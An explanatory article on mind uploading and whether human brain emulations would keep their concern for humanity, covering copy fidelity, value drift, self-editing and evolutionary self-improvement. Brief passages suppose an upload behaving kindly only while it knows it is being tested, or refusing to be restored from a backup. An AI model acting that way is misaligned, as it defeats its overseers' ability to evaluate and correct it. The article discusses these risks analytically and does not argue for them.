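# Would uploaded minds still care about humanity? Self-interest and concern for others after mind uploading

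## What an uploaded mind is, and what is being asked about its motives

Mind uploading is the hypothetical copying of a person's mind from their brain into a computer. The resulting software, called an upload or emulation, would reproduce the workings of that person's brain closely enough to think, remember and choose as they did. Nobody has made one, but philosophers, neuroscientists and a few companies discuss what uploads would be like, including what they would want. Most people care at least a little about strangers, but an upload would not age, might exist in several copies, and might need little from other people beyond electricity and repairs. It could keep caring about biological humans, the billions still living in their original bodies, or it could stop caring about them or come to treat them as a resource.

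### From brain to software

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divides the work into three steps. First, technicians would scan the brain's structure, at a resolution that experts consulted for the roadmap put at about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Software would then turn the images into a model of which nerve cells connect to each other and the rules by which each cell responds to its inputs. Finally, a computer would run the model, connected to a simulated body and perhaps a simulated world. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) notes that many people expect the first scans to destroy the brain, because technicians would freeze it and analyse it layer by layer. It also describes a gradual method, in which tiny devices learn to reproduce the behaviour of single neurons and then replace them, and a nondestructive method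 that leaves the original person alive alongside the copy.

Sandberg and Bostrom's working hypothesis is that engineers could copy a mind without understanding it. They would need only a full list of the brain's parts and the local rules those parts follow, and the higher-level properties would emerge when the model ran. Engineers would therefore not have to program kindness into an upload. If the person was kind and the copy was good, the upload would be kind too. But engineers also couldn't find kindness by inspecting the program, so they would have to judge an upload's motives from its behavior and from how well its inner activity matched the original's.

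An emulation must meet a stricter standard than a simulation. In Sandberg and Bostrom's formal version, a brain has a state $x(t)$ that changes by a rule, $x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))$, where $I$ is the input, and its behaviour is some function of that state. A second system with rule $F$ simulates the brain if it produces the same behaviour, within a tolerance, from the same inputs. It emulates the brain only if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$ when the two systems' states are matched up. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, a diary model could write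 generous sentences without anything inside it that worked like the writer's generosity, so the question about motives concerns emulations.

Because brains are noisy, even a good emulation would not make all the same choices as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that the copy stay within the range of what the original would have done under the same noise. A faithful copy of a charitable person would have the same tendency to give, but might give to a different charity on a different day.

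The roadmap also sets out levels of success. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of typical human behaviour and learning. An individual emulation is recognisably a particular person, with most of that person's memories and skills. Asking whether an upload would *keep* its concern for others makes sense only for an individual emulation, because a species-generic one would presumably have some concern for others, but not that of any particular person. The roadmap sets aside whether an upload is conscious and whether it is the same person as the original. Chalmers addresses both questions. He leans towards thinking that a good enough upload would be conscious, and he is unsure whether it would be him. An upload's motives are a separate question, since an upload that was not Chalmers could still care about the people he cares about.

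### How far the technology has come

Researchers have partial models of worms and flies, and only proofs of concept for mice and humans. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten wiring diagrams of its nervous system, along with simulated worms that reproduce basic behaviours. Complete wiring diagrams also exist for the adult fruit fly, and models built on them predict how its feeding and grooming circuits work. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre. The largest human piece is about the same size, 0.00007% of the whole, and people have fully checked the tracing of just 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Not much has changed in 2026. According to the forum memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the most advanced worm model runs on fixed connection strengths and cannot learn. In September,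 after enthusiasts had wired a newly mapped male fly's nervous system to video games, Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Max Schons, a co-author of the 2025 report, writes in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* that he expects a human brain to run on a computer "likely in the next few decades". The 2026 memo quotes his more exact guess, the late 2040s on optimistic assumptions, with a possible delay of 20 to 50 years. The memo interprets even that as a forecast of a generic brain that does not learn, rather than a copy of anyone's personality.

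In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced in March that his firm, Eon Systems, had connected a model of the fly's brain to a virtual body, which then walked, groomed and fed. He conceded that the fly could not form long-term memories. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* replied that the walking and grooming were routines already programmed into the virtual body, and that the brain model only switched them on. Even random signals could make such a body appear to behave like a fly. The same objection applies to motives. If an upload behaved kindly because its operators had added a rule that made it do so, we could learn nothing from its kindness about what the copied person's mind now wanted.

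None of these models has anything that corresponds to concern for others, so nobody can upload a person and observe how they treat people. All the evidence about an upload's motives is therefore indirect. The engineers have not tried to answer the question in their writing either. Zanichelli and colleagues state that they leave out ethics, consciousness and the preservation of personality, and the workshop behind the 2008 roadmap also avoided questions of identity and ethics.

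### Words for motives

A *self-interested* motive is a wish for something for one's own sake, such as survival, comfort, status or power. An *other-regarding* motive is a wish for someone else to fare well or badly, for its own sake. Most of what follows concerns the benevolent kind. The same act can come from either motive. For example, one person might get a flu vaccination to avoid a week in bed, while another gets it to avoid infecting her grandfather.

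Philosophers also distinguish *terminal* value, which a thing has for someone who wants it for its own sake, from *instrumental* value, which it has as a means to something else. A woman saving up to visit an old friend wants the money only to buy a train ticket, and the ticket only to get there, but she wants her friend's company for its own sake.

The two distinctions are easy to confuse, especially over survival. An upload that fought to keep its computers running might want to live for its own sake or to be around for its grandchildren. The struggle would look the same from outside, so it would not prove that the upload was selfish. Pleasant behaviour does not prove concern either, since a shopkeeper who is friendly only for the sake of trade has no reason to stay friendly once the customers stop buying. When people ask whether uploads would still care about humanity, they usually mean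 terminal concern, which would continue even if humanity were no longer useful to the uploads.

Copying makes "one's own sake" harder to define. Chalmers imagines a man called Dave whose body survives a nondestructive scan as "BioDave" while a copy, "DigiDave", runs on a computer. Suppose DigiDave gives up some of his computing time to pay BioDave's medical bills. He is looking after himself if they are one person and being generous if they are two, though his feelings might be identical either way.

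### Substrate, situation and augmentation

Discussions of uploading often treat three changes as one. In a single sentence of his announcement, Andregg promises an upload that is free from illness and death, can run faster than real time, can be edited by its owner, and still has "your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions". Each promise needs its own argument, because an argument for one may not support the others.

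The change of *substrate* is the move from brain tissue to computer hardware with everything else held fixed. Chalmers imagines replacing every neuron with a computational element that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and connecting the elements as the neurons were connected. He assumes that computation can reproduce what neurons do. If it can, the new system will behave as the brain would have, and the change of substrate alone would not make an upload care less about anyone, although errors in a real copy might.

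The change of *situation* covers all the upload's circumstances. An upload does not age, can keep backups, and may have copies of itself for company or competition. It might also think faster than biological humans, though how much faster is in dispute. Andregg points out that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons, while *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates five times human speed at most, because thousands of processors would have to finish each tiny step together before starting the next. An upload would also depend on hardware that somebody would have to keep paying for. The same memo estimates that one upload would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips, at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The memo's estimates are rough and were made partly with an AI model's help. The upload's social position could be just as insecure. Chalmers observes that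 if the original person survives the scan, it is natural to hold that the possessions and the friends are the original's and not the copy's.

A person whose character had not changed might still act differently in such circumstances, as people do when they inherit a fortune or fall into debt. If uploads were less generous than they had been before uploading, that alone would not show that they had come to value other people less, because they might just be afraid of being unable to pay the bill.

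*Augmentation* is deliberate change to the mind beyond what the copied person had, such as much higher intelligence or edited emotions. Chalmers treats it as a later step, after uploading, and an upload could decline it. The same 2026 memo expresses caution about augmentation because drugs and small genetic differences already alter personality, and making someone far cleverer is a much larger intervention whose effects would be hard to interpret. This concern applies to augmented uploads, so it isn't an objection to uploading in general. Likewise, an argument that a faithful copy keeps its values doesn't show that the copy would still have them after rewriting its own mind.

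### Four attitudes to humanity

An upload's computers might share a power grid with a town, and a hard winter might leave too little electricity for both. An upload with *concern* for the townspeople would use less power because it wants them to be warm. An upload with *indifference* toward them would give their welfare no weight and draw whatever power it could use. An upload that makes *instrumental use* of them would keep the electricians' houses heated because the electricians repair its computers. A *hostile* upload would cut the town off because it wants the people there to suffer.

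Neither indifference nor instrumental use involves ill will, but either could leave most of the town in the cold. An upload that uses people has a reason to keep some of them well, while an indifferent one may want nothing from the town.

Most living people care a great deal about a few others, mildly about their neighbours and faintly about distant strangers, and they also rely on many of those same people for practical purposes. An upload made from such a person would start with the same mix of concern and reliance. It might remain devoted to its own children but lose interest in the rest of the species, so evidence that uploads would love their families would not show whether they would care about humanity at large.

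### What could count as evidence

Philosophical argument can show what follows from an assumption. For example, if a copy reproduces whatever made a person care about others, philosophers can ask whether anything could still make the copy stop caring. Argument can also show which assumption the conclusion depends on most, but it cannot establish that engineers will ever build a copy that good.

In models of choice and competition, the modeller assigns preferences to agents, then works out what they would do in a given situation or which of them would multiply if they had to compete for hardware. Such models can reveal pressures that no single upload intends or notices. But because the modeller chooses the preferences, a model in which every agent is selfish is not evidence that uploads would be selfish.

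In experiments on living people, researchers can alter one thing, such as a participant's brain chemistry or sense of power, and measure what the participant then does for strangers. If the change affects concern for others, an upload that differed in the same way might also care more or less about others. These experiments are limited evidence about uploads, however, because the participants keep their bodies, expect to die, and usually undergo only small and temporary changes.

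Surveys can indicate who approves of uploading and who might volunteer, which matters because a faithful copy starts with the motives of the person scanned. They can also record what people close to the technology believe. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, polled 22 people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of later revival. Respondents thought emulation was the revival method most likely to arrive first, but disagreed about whether it would really bring anyone back. Such surveys record what respondents believe, so they cannot show how an upload would behave a century into its existence.

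The evidence is thinnest for augmentation, because nobody has ever made a person far more intelligent than any human being and then watched what they came to want. A new situation or a flawed copy has loose parallels in ordinary life, since people inherit fortunes, lose their health and take drugs that alter their feelings.

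## The argument that a faithful copy keeps its concern for others

The simplest reason to expect an upload to care about humanity is that the original person did. If a woman sends money to flood victims abroad, she does so because of something in the way her brain works. Engineers who reproduced the way her brain works should therefore get a copy that sends money too. Contributors to internet forums have debated this reasoning since at least 2013. In steps, it goes like this:

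1. What a person does depends on the state of their mind and on what reaches it from outside.
2. A faithful copy starts in the same state as the original and has the same rules for responding to whatever reaches it.
3. The copy will therefore respond as the original would have responded to the same experiences.
4. So the copy's concern for others can come to differ from the original's only if the copy has different experiences or if someone edits its mind.

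In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, a rule $f$ turns a brain's state and input into its next state. If the original and the copy start in the same state $x(0)$ and share the rule $f$, they will stay in the same state as each other for as long as they receive the same inputs. Any behaviour that depends only on the state will also match. If the copy treats people differently, then the starting state, the rule or the inputs must have been different. A poor scan or later editing could alter the starting state or the rule. Because brains are noisy, the two would share tendencies but might not make every choice alike.

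Nothing in these steps is specific to kindness. The same reasoning implies that a faithful copy of a cruel man would be cruel.

### What counts as the mind's state

People who believe that a non-physical soul influences their choices can reject the argument, because a brain scan would miss the soul. For everyone else, the difficulty is deciding where the mind ends. The adrenal glands, for example, sit above the kidneys and release hormones that reach the brain through the blood. If the glands are part of the mind, a copy without them starts in a different state. If they aren't, the copy still receives different inputs unless a simulated body supplies the hormones. Either way, the copy won't behave as the original did unless someone reproduces the hormones' effects. Experiments would be needed to show whether bodily signals make much difference to how people treat strangers.

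Philosophers also disagree about whether an upload would feel anything. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, so a computer could be conscious if engineers organised it correctly. Biological theorists think that only living things can be conscious. But as the economist Robin Hanson observes in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), a good brain model would have to act as if it had feelings either way, because it must act like the original brain. The woman's copy would send the money to the flood victims and explain that it could not bear to think of families on rooftops. If concern for others requires feeling something, the argument cannot show that the copy has any, but if concern is whatever leads a person to help when she has nothing to gain, the copy has it whether or not it is conscious.

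Copying also preserves the difference between real concern and friendliness that serves self-interest. If the shopkeeper is friendly only for the sake of trade, a copy would lose interest in customers who stopped buying. But a copy would go on helping people if the original helped them even when it left her worse off, and would have done so even if nobody ever found out.

### How good the copy has to be

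The argument applies only to faithful copies, which by definition have the original's state, so a bad copy would not refute it. The practical questions are whether engineers could make a faithful copy and whether they could tell that they had.

Hanson expects that most early brain models would get important details wrong, such as the way hormones regulate emotions, and would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Those failures would at least be obvious. Some optimists suggest that any brain model that works at all will have roughly the right motives. This would be a safe assumption if kindness depended on the same brain systems as speech, memory and planning, because an error that destroyed kindness would disrupt those abilities too. But an error in a system that mainly handles emotion might leave an upload articulate and good at its job but colder than the original, and its employers might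 see nothing that needed fixing.

The fidelity argument also depends on the method of copying. In the forum essay *3. Uploading*, part of a series on AI and ethics, Roger Dearnaley suggests that instead of modeling a person's neurons, engineers might collect an enormous amount of data about that person and train an AI model to behave as they do. He thinks these technical details hardly matter, which may be right for his purposes. But such a model, like the language model trained on a diary, would have to extrapolate to situations its data didn't cover, including waking up as software.

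### The first minute and the 999,999th

An upload's inputs would differ from the original's as soon as it woke up. The argument therefore shows only that a copy of the woman would change as she would have if she had gone through the same things, not that it would stay as she was. Suppose engineers run two copies from one scan of her brain. One wakes in a simulated house and talks to her family every day. The other wakes in a simulated office and learns that it must earn money to pay for its own computers. Both start with her concern for flood victims, but a year later the second may have stopped giving. That result is consistent with the argument, since she might also have stopped giving after a year in that office.

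An upload's connection to the world can matter as much as the quality of the copy. Hanson thinks that even a good upload would probably go mad or attempt suicide with no such connection. But very crude eyes, ears and fingers, he thinks, might be enough to make its life worth living and to let it do work such as writing novels or doing mathematics.

A sceptic can ask what altruism depends on. An altruist who imagines being uploaded may say that she would still want roughly what she wants now, but she may be describing the values she endorses rather than what she would actually do. Her altruism might depend on empathy, the capacity to share some of what other people feel, and she might lose that empathy if she could no longer relate to biological humans. She could still believe that flood victims matter but no longer be moved by their suffering to send help.

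The altruist's defender can answer that nothing would change in the first minute. The upload would wake with the original's memories, habits and capacity for empathy, and a minute of new experience would change its attitude to humanity only if the same minute would have changed the original's. The sceptic can accept this and reply that the upload's values might have drifted by the 999,999th minute. That minute comes a little under two years after waking, or less than five months by the calendar if the upload runs at five times human speed. The upload might have made protecting its values its first task, but evolution left the human brain so tangled that the upload might not learn how in time.

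These two positions are compatible. If losing touch with biological people weakens an upload's empathy, its concern has changed because of different inputs, which the argument allows. The sceptic has not found a mistake in the argument's steps, but has shown that we can conclude little from them about an upload whose life is very unlike the original's. The first minute still has some practical importance, because the upload wants what the original wanted during that time and can act on it. It could store a backup of its mind as it was on waking, or ask old friends to tell it if it seems to care less about others.

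People who expect uploads to lose interest in humanity sometimes illustrate the idea with fiction. In the comic *Watchmen*, Dr. Manhattan gains godlike powers after a laboratory accident and gradually becomes detached from human affairs. The narrator of Ted Chiang's story "Understand" becomes vastly more intelligent after a medical treatment and cares mainly about perfecting his own mind. Such stories can suggest possibilities, but they are not evidence, because an author can make a character turn out however the plot requires. Chiang's story includes a second superintelligent man, who wants to save the world. The characters in both works also gain immense new abilities, so they resemble augmented uploads more than faithful copies.

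### Whether an upload is still human

Another objection is that an uploaded person has lost their humanity by definition, because only an ordinary, unaltered human being is human. On this view, a computer model of a person is not a person, just as a computer model of wood is not wood, even if it burns in a simulated fire.

This settles what to call the upload but leaves its motives open. Even if everyone agrees to call an upload's hunger, grief and concern only simulated, we can still ask whether its simulated concern would lead it to make a real bank transfer to real flood victims. Someone who accepts the definition can consistently answer that it probably would, as long as the copy included all the usual human limitations.

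The objector may also argue that a mind that was never hungry, thirsty or tired might want very different things, since people spend much of an ordinary day sleeping, eating and earning money to feed a family. One answer is that many people in rich countries hardly ever worry about food or shelter, and their friends don't consider them any less human. Someone who can't eat normally because of illness can still love her children. An uploaded person who had to pay for computing instead of rent would still have to earn money. And if concern for others does depend on hunger, boredom or curiosity, designers could simulate them.

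These examples show that people can care about others without worrying much about their own physical needs. But a well-fed student still gets hungry several times a day, and the woman who cannot eat normally still feels tiredness and pain. Nobody has met a person who lacked all of these feelings, so the examples cannot show whether someone with no physical needs would care as much about others.

An upload might also lose its allegiance to humanity because it no longer belonged to humanity. How likely this is depends on why the original person cared about others. If she helped the flood victims because they were fellow humans, learning that she was now software might weaken her concern. But if she helped them because they were cold and frightened, it should make no difference. Suppose that, before she was uploaded, scientists convinced her that she had been an upload since childhood and that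 her body was a simulation. If she would still care about strangers, then a faithful copy that heard the same news on waking should too. She might be wrong about how she would react, though, and most people have never had to consider it.

The dispute over the word "human" can also become a dispute about what is worth preserving. Imagine that someone copies every person on Earth into a computer and then kills all the biological originals. Many people would say that this destroyed humanity, or at least that the copies did not make the killing any less murderous. Others would say that some of what we value had been lost and some had survived, as happens more gradually when an eighteen-year-old grows to be eighty. On either view, most of the copies would presumably be appalled, because they would faithfully reproduce people who abhor mass murder. The example therefore does not suggest that uploads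 would be indifferent to biological humans.

### Outgrown toys

If an upload's mind developed far enough, it might outgrow other people, just as a small child may treasure her alphabet blocks and then ignore them a few years later, when she can picture every interesting arrangement in her head.

The comparison works only if the upload values people the way the child valued the blocks. She wanted the blocks to make patterns, and she stopped needing them once she could make patterns without them. We value other people partly as a means too, because they entertain us or teach us things. But most of us also care a little about people who do neither. A guest who leaves a party early because he finds everyone dull still doesn't want them to be hurt.

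It is harder to be sure how much of one's concern is terminal. A man may sincerely believe that he values other people for their own sake when part of what he values is their company or their admiration. If he has never had to do without either, he has had no chance to find out. After uploading, a perfectly faithful copy of him could get all the company it wanted from other uploads and lose interest in biological humans without any change in its values. It might only have learned what the original's values had been all along, and that could disappoint the copy as well as other people.

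Terminal concern can fade too. Small children may love a particular blanket for its own sake, but many no longer treasure it as adults. In both this case and the block case, though, the child's mind has grown enormously in the meantime, and an upload that was only a copy would not have grown in that way. The comparison is more worrying for augmented uploads, as are comparisons between unaugmented humans and insects or infants.

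### Human desires and other people's desires

A faithful copy would keep the original's selfishness as well as their kindness. Dearnaley makes this point against people who assume that humans must be aligned with human values because they have human values. AI researchers call a system aligned if it reliably wants what the people it serves want. An upload would have human desires, and Dearnaley expects it would be as upset as anyone else at being treated as a slave or a second-class citizen. But a person can have human desires without wanting to satisfy anyone else's, and people with the same desires can come into conflict, as when two hungry people want the same loaf of bread.

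Dearnaley argues that if people were reliably aligned with one another, they would never have needed locks or police. He cites Stalin, who had human desires and was a disaster for the people he ruled, and adds that very few autocrats have served their citizens well, although he admits that autocrats may be a biased sample. He also allows that most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, which makes them less dangerous than a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. But a fully aligned agent, in his sense, would have no self-interested desires. It would want to survive only so that it could go on helping, and he thinks that even extremely good parents fall short of this.

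No biological human is aligned with humanity by such a demanding standard either. Uploads could fail to meet it and still care about others as much as people do now. Dearnaley's deeper worry is about power. Laws keep ordinary people reasonably well behaved because nobody is vastly more capable than everyone else, but an upload might run faster than a biological human, copy itself and upgrade its own intelligence. He imagines an upload with Stalin's morals that upgraded itself further than anyone else had, and points out that its victims would include other uploads, because uploads would not be aligned with one another either. He concludes that uploading is more dangerous than artificial intelligence. He thinks that to make uploading safe, society would first need an aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload to enforce the law.

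Much of this danger comes from the upload's new situation and from augmentation, so it does not show that copying makes anyone more selfish, only that keeping the same motives may not be enough to protect others. Among people of roughly equal power, a faint concern for strangers is often enough because self-interest and the law also help keep the peace. An upload that shared a power grid with a town might have the usual faint concern for the townspeople and give up a little electricity for them. If giving up more would noticeably slow its thinking, and nobody could force it to, some of the houses might stay cold. The upload would be no less caring than the original, who never had to choose between her own mind and a town's heating.

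A commenter on Dearnaley's essay proposed editing an emulation to make it more benevolent than the original, since researchers could read and change every part of it. The commenter called the idea dystopian and would accept it only if humanity's survival were at stake. Dearnaley expects that turning an upload into a selfless agent would be even harder than building an aligned AI, and somebody would also have to persuade every upload to agree. An upload edited this way would no longer be a faithful copy, so the original's good character would not be enough reason to trust it, and people would have to rely on the skill and intentions of whoever did the editing.

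An unedited copy starts with the same mix of motives as the original. If a woman sends money to flood victims, underpays her cleaner and refuses to speak to her brother, her copy would be inclined to do all three. Most people care about distant strangers sincerely but not very much, and a copy would care about them as much as the original did on the day of the scan.

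## How motives could change after uploading

After the scan, ordinary experience could wear down an upload's concern for strangers, or the upload could edit its own desires. It could also make itself far more intelligent and find that its values had changed as well. Writers on the subject call gradual, unchosen change *value drift*. A woman's values have drifted if she gives a little less to flood relief each year without noticing, but not if she reads about malaria and decides to give the money to a malaria charity instead.

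### A strange life

Experience changes everyone's values. People pick up convictions from books and friends, often ones their parents disapprove of. But most people's values change while they live among other biological humans, and an upload might lose touch with them.

Speed alone could weaken an upload's ties to biological humans. To an upload running at five times human speed, a friend's weekly phone call would seem to come every five weeks, and the friend would seem to talk at a fifth of the normal pace. The upload could pause itself between calls and slow down for the conversation, but it would lose the extra time it gained by running fast. Or it could live with other uploads. People evolved in small foraging bands, so a few dozen companions might be enough to keep it sane, but it would have no particular reason to think about biological humans.

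In the introduction to *Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014), a collection of essays on uploads and thinking machines, Damien Broderick describes how people can become loyal to new groups. On a standard evolutionary account, people are altruistic towards relatives because they share genes, but brains and cultures can misdirect this altruism. Young men die in battle for unrelated comrades, a nation or a religion. An upload that lived among other uploads might become devoted to them in the same way, and be as unselfish as before but towards different people. It might also come to hold the flattering belief that uploads are better than biological humans.

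The same collection includes "The Values and Directions of Uploaded Minds", a chapter by Nicole Olson, a transhumanist writer (transhumanists want to use technology to go beyond human limits). Olson treats uploading as a tipping point in values. She discusses how uploaded minds could leap up the hierarchy of motivations, stop valuing whole classes of things, and start valuing new ones. This hierarchy usually has food and safety at the bottom, with friendship and achievement further up.

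Changes like these could strengthen or weaken concern for humanity. An upload that never had to think about food might have more attention to spare for flood victims. But it might stop valuing farmers if it had valued them only for what they grew. Or it might discover music that no biological ear can hear and spend so much time on it that it seldom thought about anyone, though it would still help if asked.

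Most contributors to the last third of *Intelligence Unbound*, which deals with values, are optimistic about a future full of uploads, according to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. Many of them look forward to uploading, so their optimism is weak evidence about how uploading would go. The reviewer wonders how much uploaded minds would care about the intuitions of mere humans.

A backup of the upload from its first day could help detect such changes. Someone could wake the backup every few years and ask it to judge how its successor was treating people. It would apply the original's standards, but it might mistake growing up for a drift in values. An eighteen-year-old who met herself at fifty might be dismayed by changes that the older woman had good reasons for.

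Undoing drift would be harder than finding it. Restoring the backup would erase everything the upload had learned since the first day, including its memories of people it had met, and the upload might regard that as dying. If it had stopped caring about biological humans, it would have little reason to agree for their sake. The arrangement would work only if the upload, while it still cared, had given someone else the power to restore the backup.

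Outside reviewers have a similar difficulty. An upload running at five times human speed would live fifty years while its old friends lived ten, so it would seem noticeably older to them at every visit, and they might not be able to tell why it had changed. Other uploads running at the same speed could monitor it and one another, but their shared way of life might change them all in the same way, and then none of them would notice.

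### Editing one's own desires

An upload's desires would be patterns in software, so the upload, or whoever ran it, could try to change them directly. Hardly anyone would set out to delete their concern for others. For example, a woman who wants flood victims to have shelter has a reason to refuse any edit she knows would remove that desire, because fewer victims would then get help. She could still lose her concern if she didn't foresee what an edit would do, or if she wanted something else more, such as a night's sleep.

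Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* describes how such editing could escalate. A person has a bad day and edits their brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less unappealing, so they edit a little more. Eventually they are perfectly satisfied and do only what they need to survive. An upload that did this would become indifferent to humanity without deciding to.

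The same thing could happen on a smaller scale. Suppose the woman lies awake thinking of families on rooftops and turns her distress down by a tenth. If distress is part of why she sends money, she will send less. She will also be less upset about sending less, so turning her distress down again will seem less serious than it did the first time.

This example is part of Sotala's broader argument that much of human nature exists because of constraints people cannot currently escape. We can't rewrite our desires, merge our minds with other people's, or hand over all our thinking to software. He expects minds to lose the traits each constraint made useful once that constraint is gone. His list of traits found in cultures worldwide includes empathy, cooperation and admiration for generosity, and he thinks enough technology would eventually produce minds with nothing recognisably human left.

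His model is an experiment that the biologist Sol Spiegelman began in 1967. Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA, a molecule that carries genes, in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself. He repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat or infect anything, and strands that dropped the unnecessary parts copied themselves faster. After 74 generations the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220. Sotala adds the example of fish in dark caves, which lose their sight over a few thousand years.

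But the RNA shrank because shorter strands outnumbered longer ones, not just because most of it had become useless. Blind fish likewise took over their caves because they wasted no energy on eyes. Both changes required a population whose members competed over many generations. Uploads might form such a population, since *If Uploads Come First* suggests that cheap copying could make the evolution of human values a powerful force again. A single upload with its own computers and no rivals would not face this competition. If it valued people for their own sake, it would not stop merely because it no longer needed them. For such an upload, the worrying part of Sotala's argument is the temptation to edit itself.

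One reader replied to Sotala that human development has shown the opposite trend. That is only mildly reassuring, because nobody in the past could edit their own desires. Sotala also mentions a remedy from Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap. It is a "singleton", a single body with the final say over the whole world. The singleton could control how minds evolved, and might itself be a group of uploads. Sotala doubts that it would work. It would also leave everyone dependent on the singleton's values, which could drift too.

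A more modest safeguard is for the upload to try each edit on a copy first, and adopt it only if the edited copy still treats people well. But some effects might take years to appear. At five times human speed, a copy would need two calendar years to live through ten years of experience. At the hourly prices estimated in the 2026 memo, that test would cost between $350 million and $1.4 billion, even if top speed cost nothing extra. Cheaper computers would lower the cost, but a copy that had stopped caring and knew it was being tested might still behave kindly until the test ended. An upload with any concern for others would also have to consider what it owed to a copy that failed.

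### A hundred small edits

Even a small risk mounts up if an upload edits itself often. The figures that follow are only an illustration, because nobody knows how risky a real edit would be. Suppose that each edit has a 1% chance of removing the upload's concern for humanity, and that the edits are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. The chance that the concern survives $n$ edits is then

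$$(1 - 0.01)^n$$

For 100 edits this comes to 37%. The upload is more likely than not to have lost its concern by the 69th.

If the upload tests every edit, catches nine in ten of the harmful ones, and undoes them, the risk from each edit falls to 0.1%. The chance that its concern survives all 100 edits then rises to $(1 - 0.001)^{100}$, or about 90%.

Real edits might not be independent, which could make the outlook better or worse. For example, all the edits might rely on one theory of how the brain handles emotion. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the theory is right and no edit does any harm, and a 1% chance that it is wrong and every edit does. Each edit still carries a 1% risk, but the upload's concern has a 99% chance of surviving all hundred edits, even without tests.

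On the other hand, an edit that slightly weakened the upload's concern for others might make the upload less careful about approving the next edit. If the risk of losing that concern rose steadily from 1% for the first edit to 3% for the last, and the upload ran no tests, the concern would have only about a 13% chance of surviving.

The tests can also all miss the same problem. If they measure only how an upload treats people it knows, they won't detect damage to its concern for strangers, no matter how often the upload runs them. An upload that keeps adjusting a rejected edit until it passes could easily end up with one that causes such damage.

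Concern for others might also fade gradually. If every edit weakened it by 1%, the upload would have about 37% of its original concern left after 100 edits. A reviewer who compared each version with the previous one would find almost no difference. To see the loss, the reviewer would have to compare the latest version with the backup from the first day.

### Breeding a cleverer mind

An upload that wanted to be more intelligent might not know what to change, since nobody understands how brains produce intelligence. It could still use evolutionary search, much as farmers bred better wheat long before anyone knew about genes. It would make many copies of itself, alter each one at random and test them all on difficult problems. Then it would copy the best performers, alter those copies at random, and so on.

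Contributors to internet forums have argued that a careless search of this kind would probably cause value drift. The search would keep whatever helped a copy solve problems, and anything the problems did not test could change by chance. It might even select for a loss of concern for others, if a copy solved more problems because it no longer stopped to worry about anyone. Most random changes to a brain are harmful, so each round would also produce many psychologically broken copies. Compassionate uploads might be too horrified by this to begin, so the uploads that went ahead might already be unusually callous.

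The search might not work at all. Sceptics expect random changes to break a brain long before they improve it. Others reply that brains are tough, since people can still function after surgeons remove half of theirs. A commenter on *Superintelligence 22*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, thinks brains are tough only against the kinds of trouble that animals meet, such as ageing and internal bleeding. Digital editing might damage parts of the mind that evolution never had to protect. The commenter suggests that a pill or two, or a small tumour, could have completely changed Gandhi's position on pacifism.

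Such damage might be hard to repair. According to the reading group's discussion post, a drug or something like it, even a simulated one, probably couldn't adjust a mind's values with much precision. If so, an upload that had lost its compassion could not restore it that way and would need an earlier backup.

An upload might eventually become clever enough to improve itself without its motives drifting further, but they might already have drifted too far by then. It could reduce this risk by leaving a long time between rounds of improvement, so that each new version could study how to make the next round safer. It could also stop when it was only somewhat cleverer than a human and use its intelligence to design a safe artificial intelligence from scratch. Judging the copies would seem slow to the uploads, because a copy needs time to attempt a hard problem. Other uploads running at the same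 speed could use that time to monitor the process.

But slowing down and stopping early work only if everyone with the technology does the same. That is an argument for strict regulation, or even for a monopoly on emulation, though it will appeal more to people who fear accidents than to those who fear what a monopolist might do.

How much harm a slight drift in values would do depends on which values drift. An upload might still enjoy human company and want power but have no compassion left. The more capable it became, the worse it could treat the people it kept around. A change in how much a goal matters to an upload may be less dangerous than gaining or losing a goal. For example, an upload that shared a power grid with a town might come to put its own thinking even further ahead of keeping the townspeople warm. If it then learned to generate vast amounts of electricity, it could have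 all the computing it wanted and still heat every house. Greater capability helps in this way only when the goals are compatible. It would not let an upload satisfy both kindness and cruelty towards the same people, but most pairs of goals do not conflict so directly.

### Insects and infants

Some people who would expect to keep their values after a change of substrate alone do not expect to keep them if they also become vastly more intelligent. One forum contributor guessed that doubling his intelligence overnight would give him radically different values within a few hours, and that after a tenfold increase his present self would find his new values incomprehensible. Some augmentations, such as a larger short-term memory, might let an upload follow longer arguments without changing its affections. Others might change its values too, if the brain does not keep values and intelligence in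 separable parts.

Pessimists suggest that a sufficiently augmented mind might regard ordinary humans the way most people regard individual insects, which they neither love nor hate because insects seem too far beneath them to matter. Such a mind might see all humans as the same, apart from minor details.

However, an augmented upload would have started out as a biological human and would know that other humans could follow it. People who look down on insects don't remember being insects. If you remembered life as a beetle and knew that other beetles could become people by the same process, you might care about beetles a good deal more, because you could sympathise with them and might think of each one as a future colleague.

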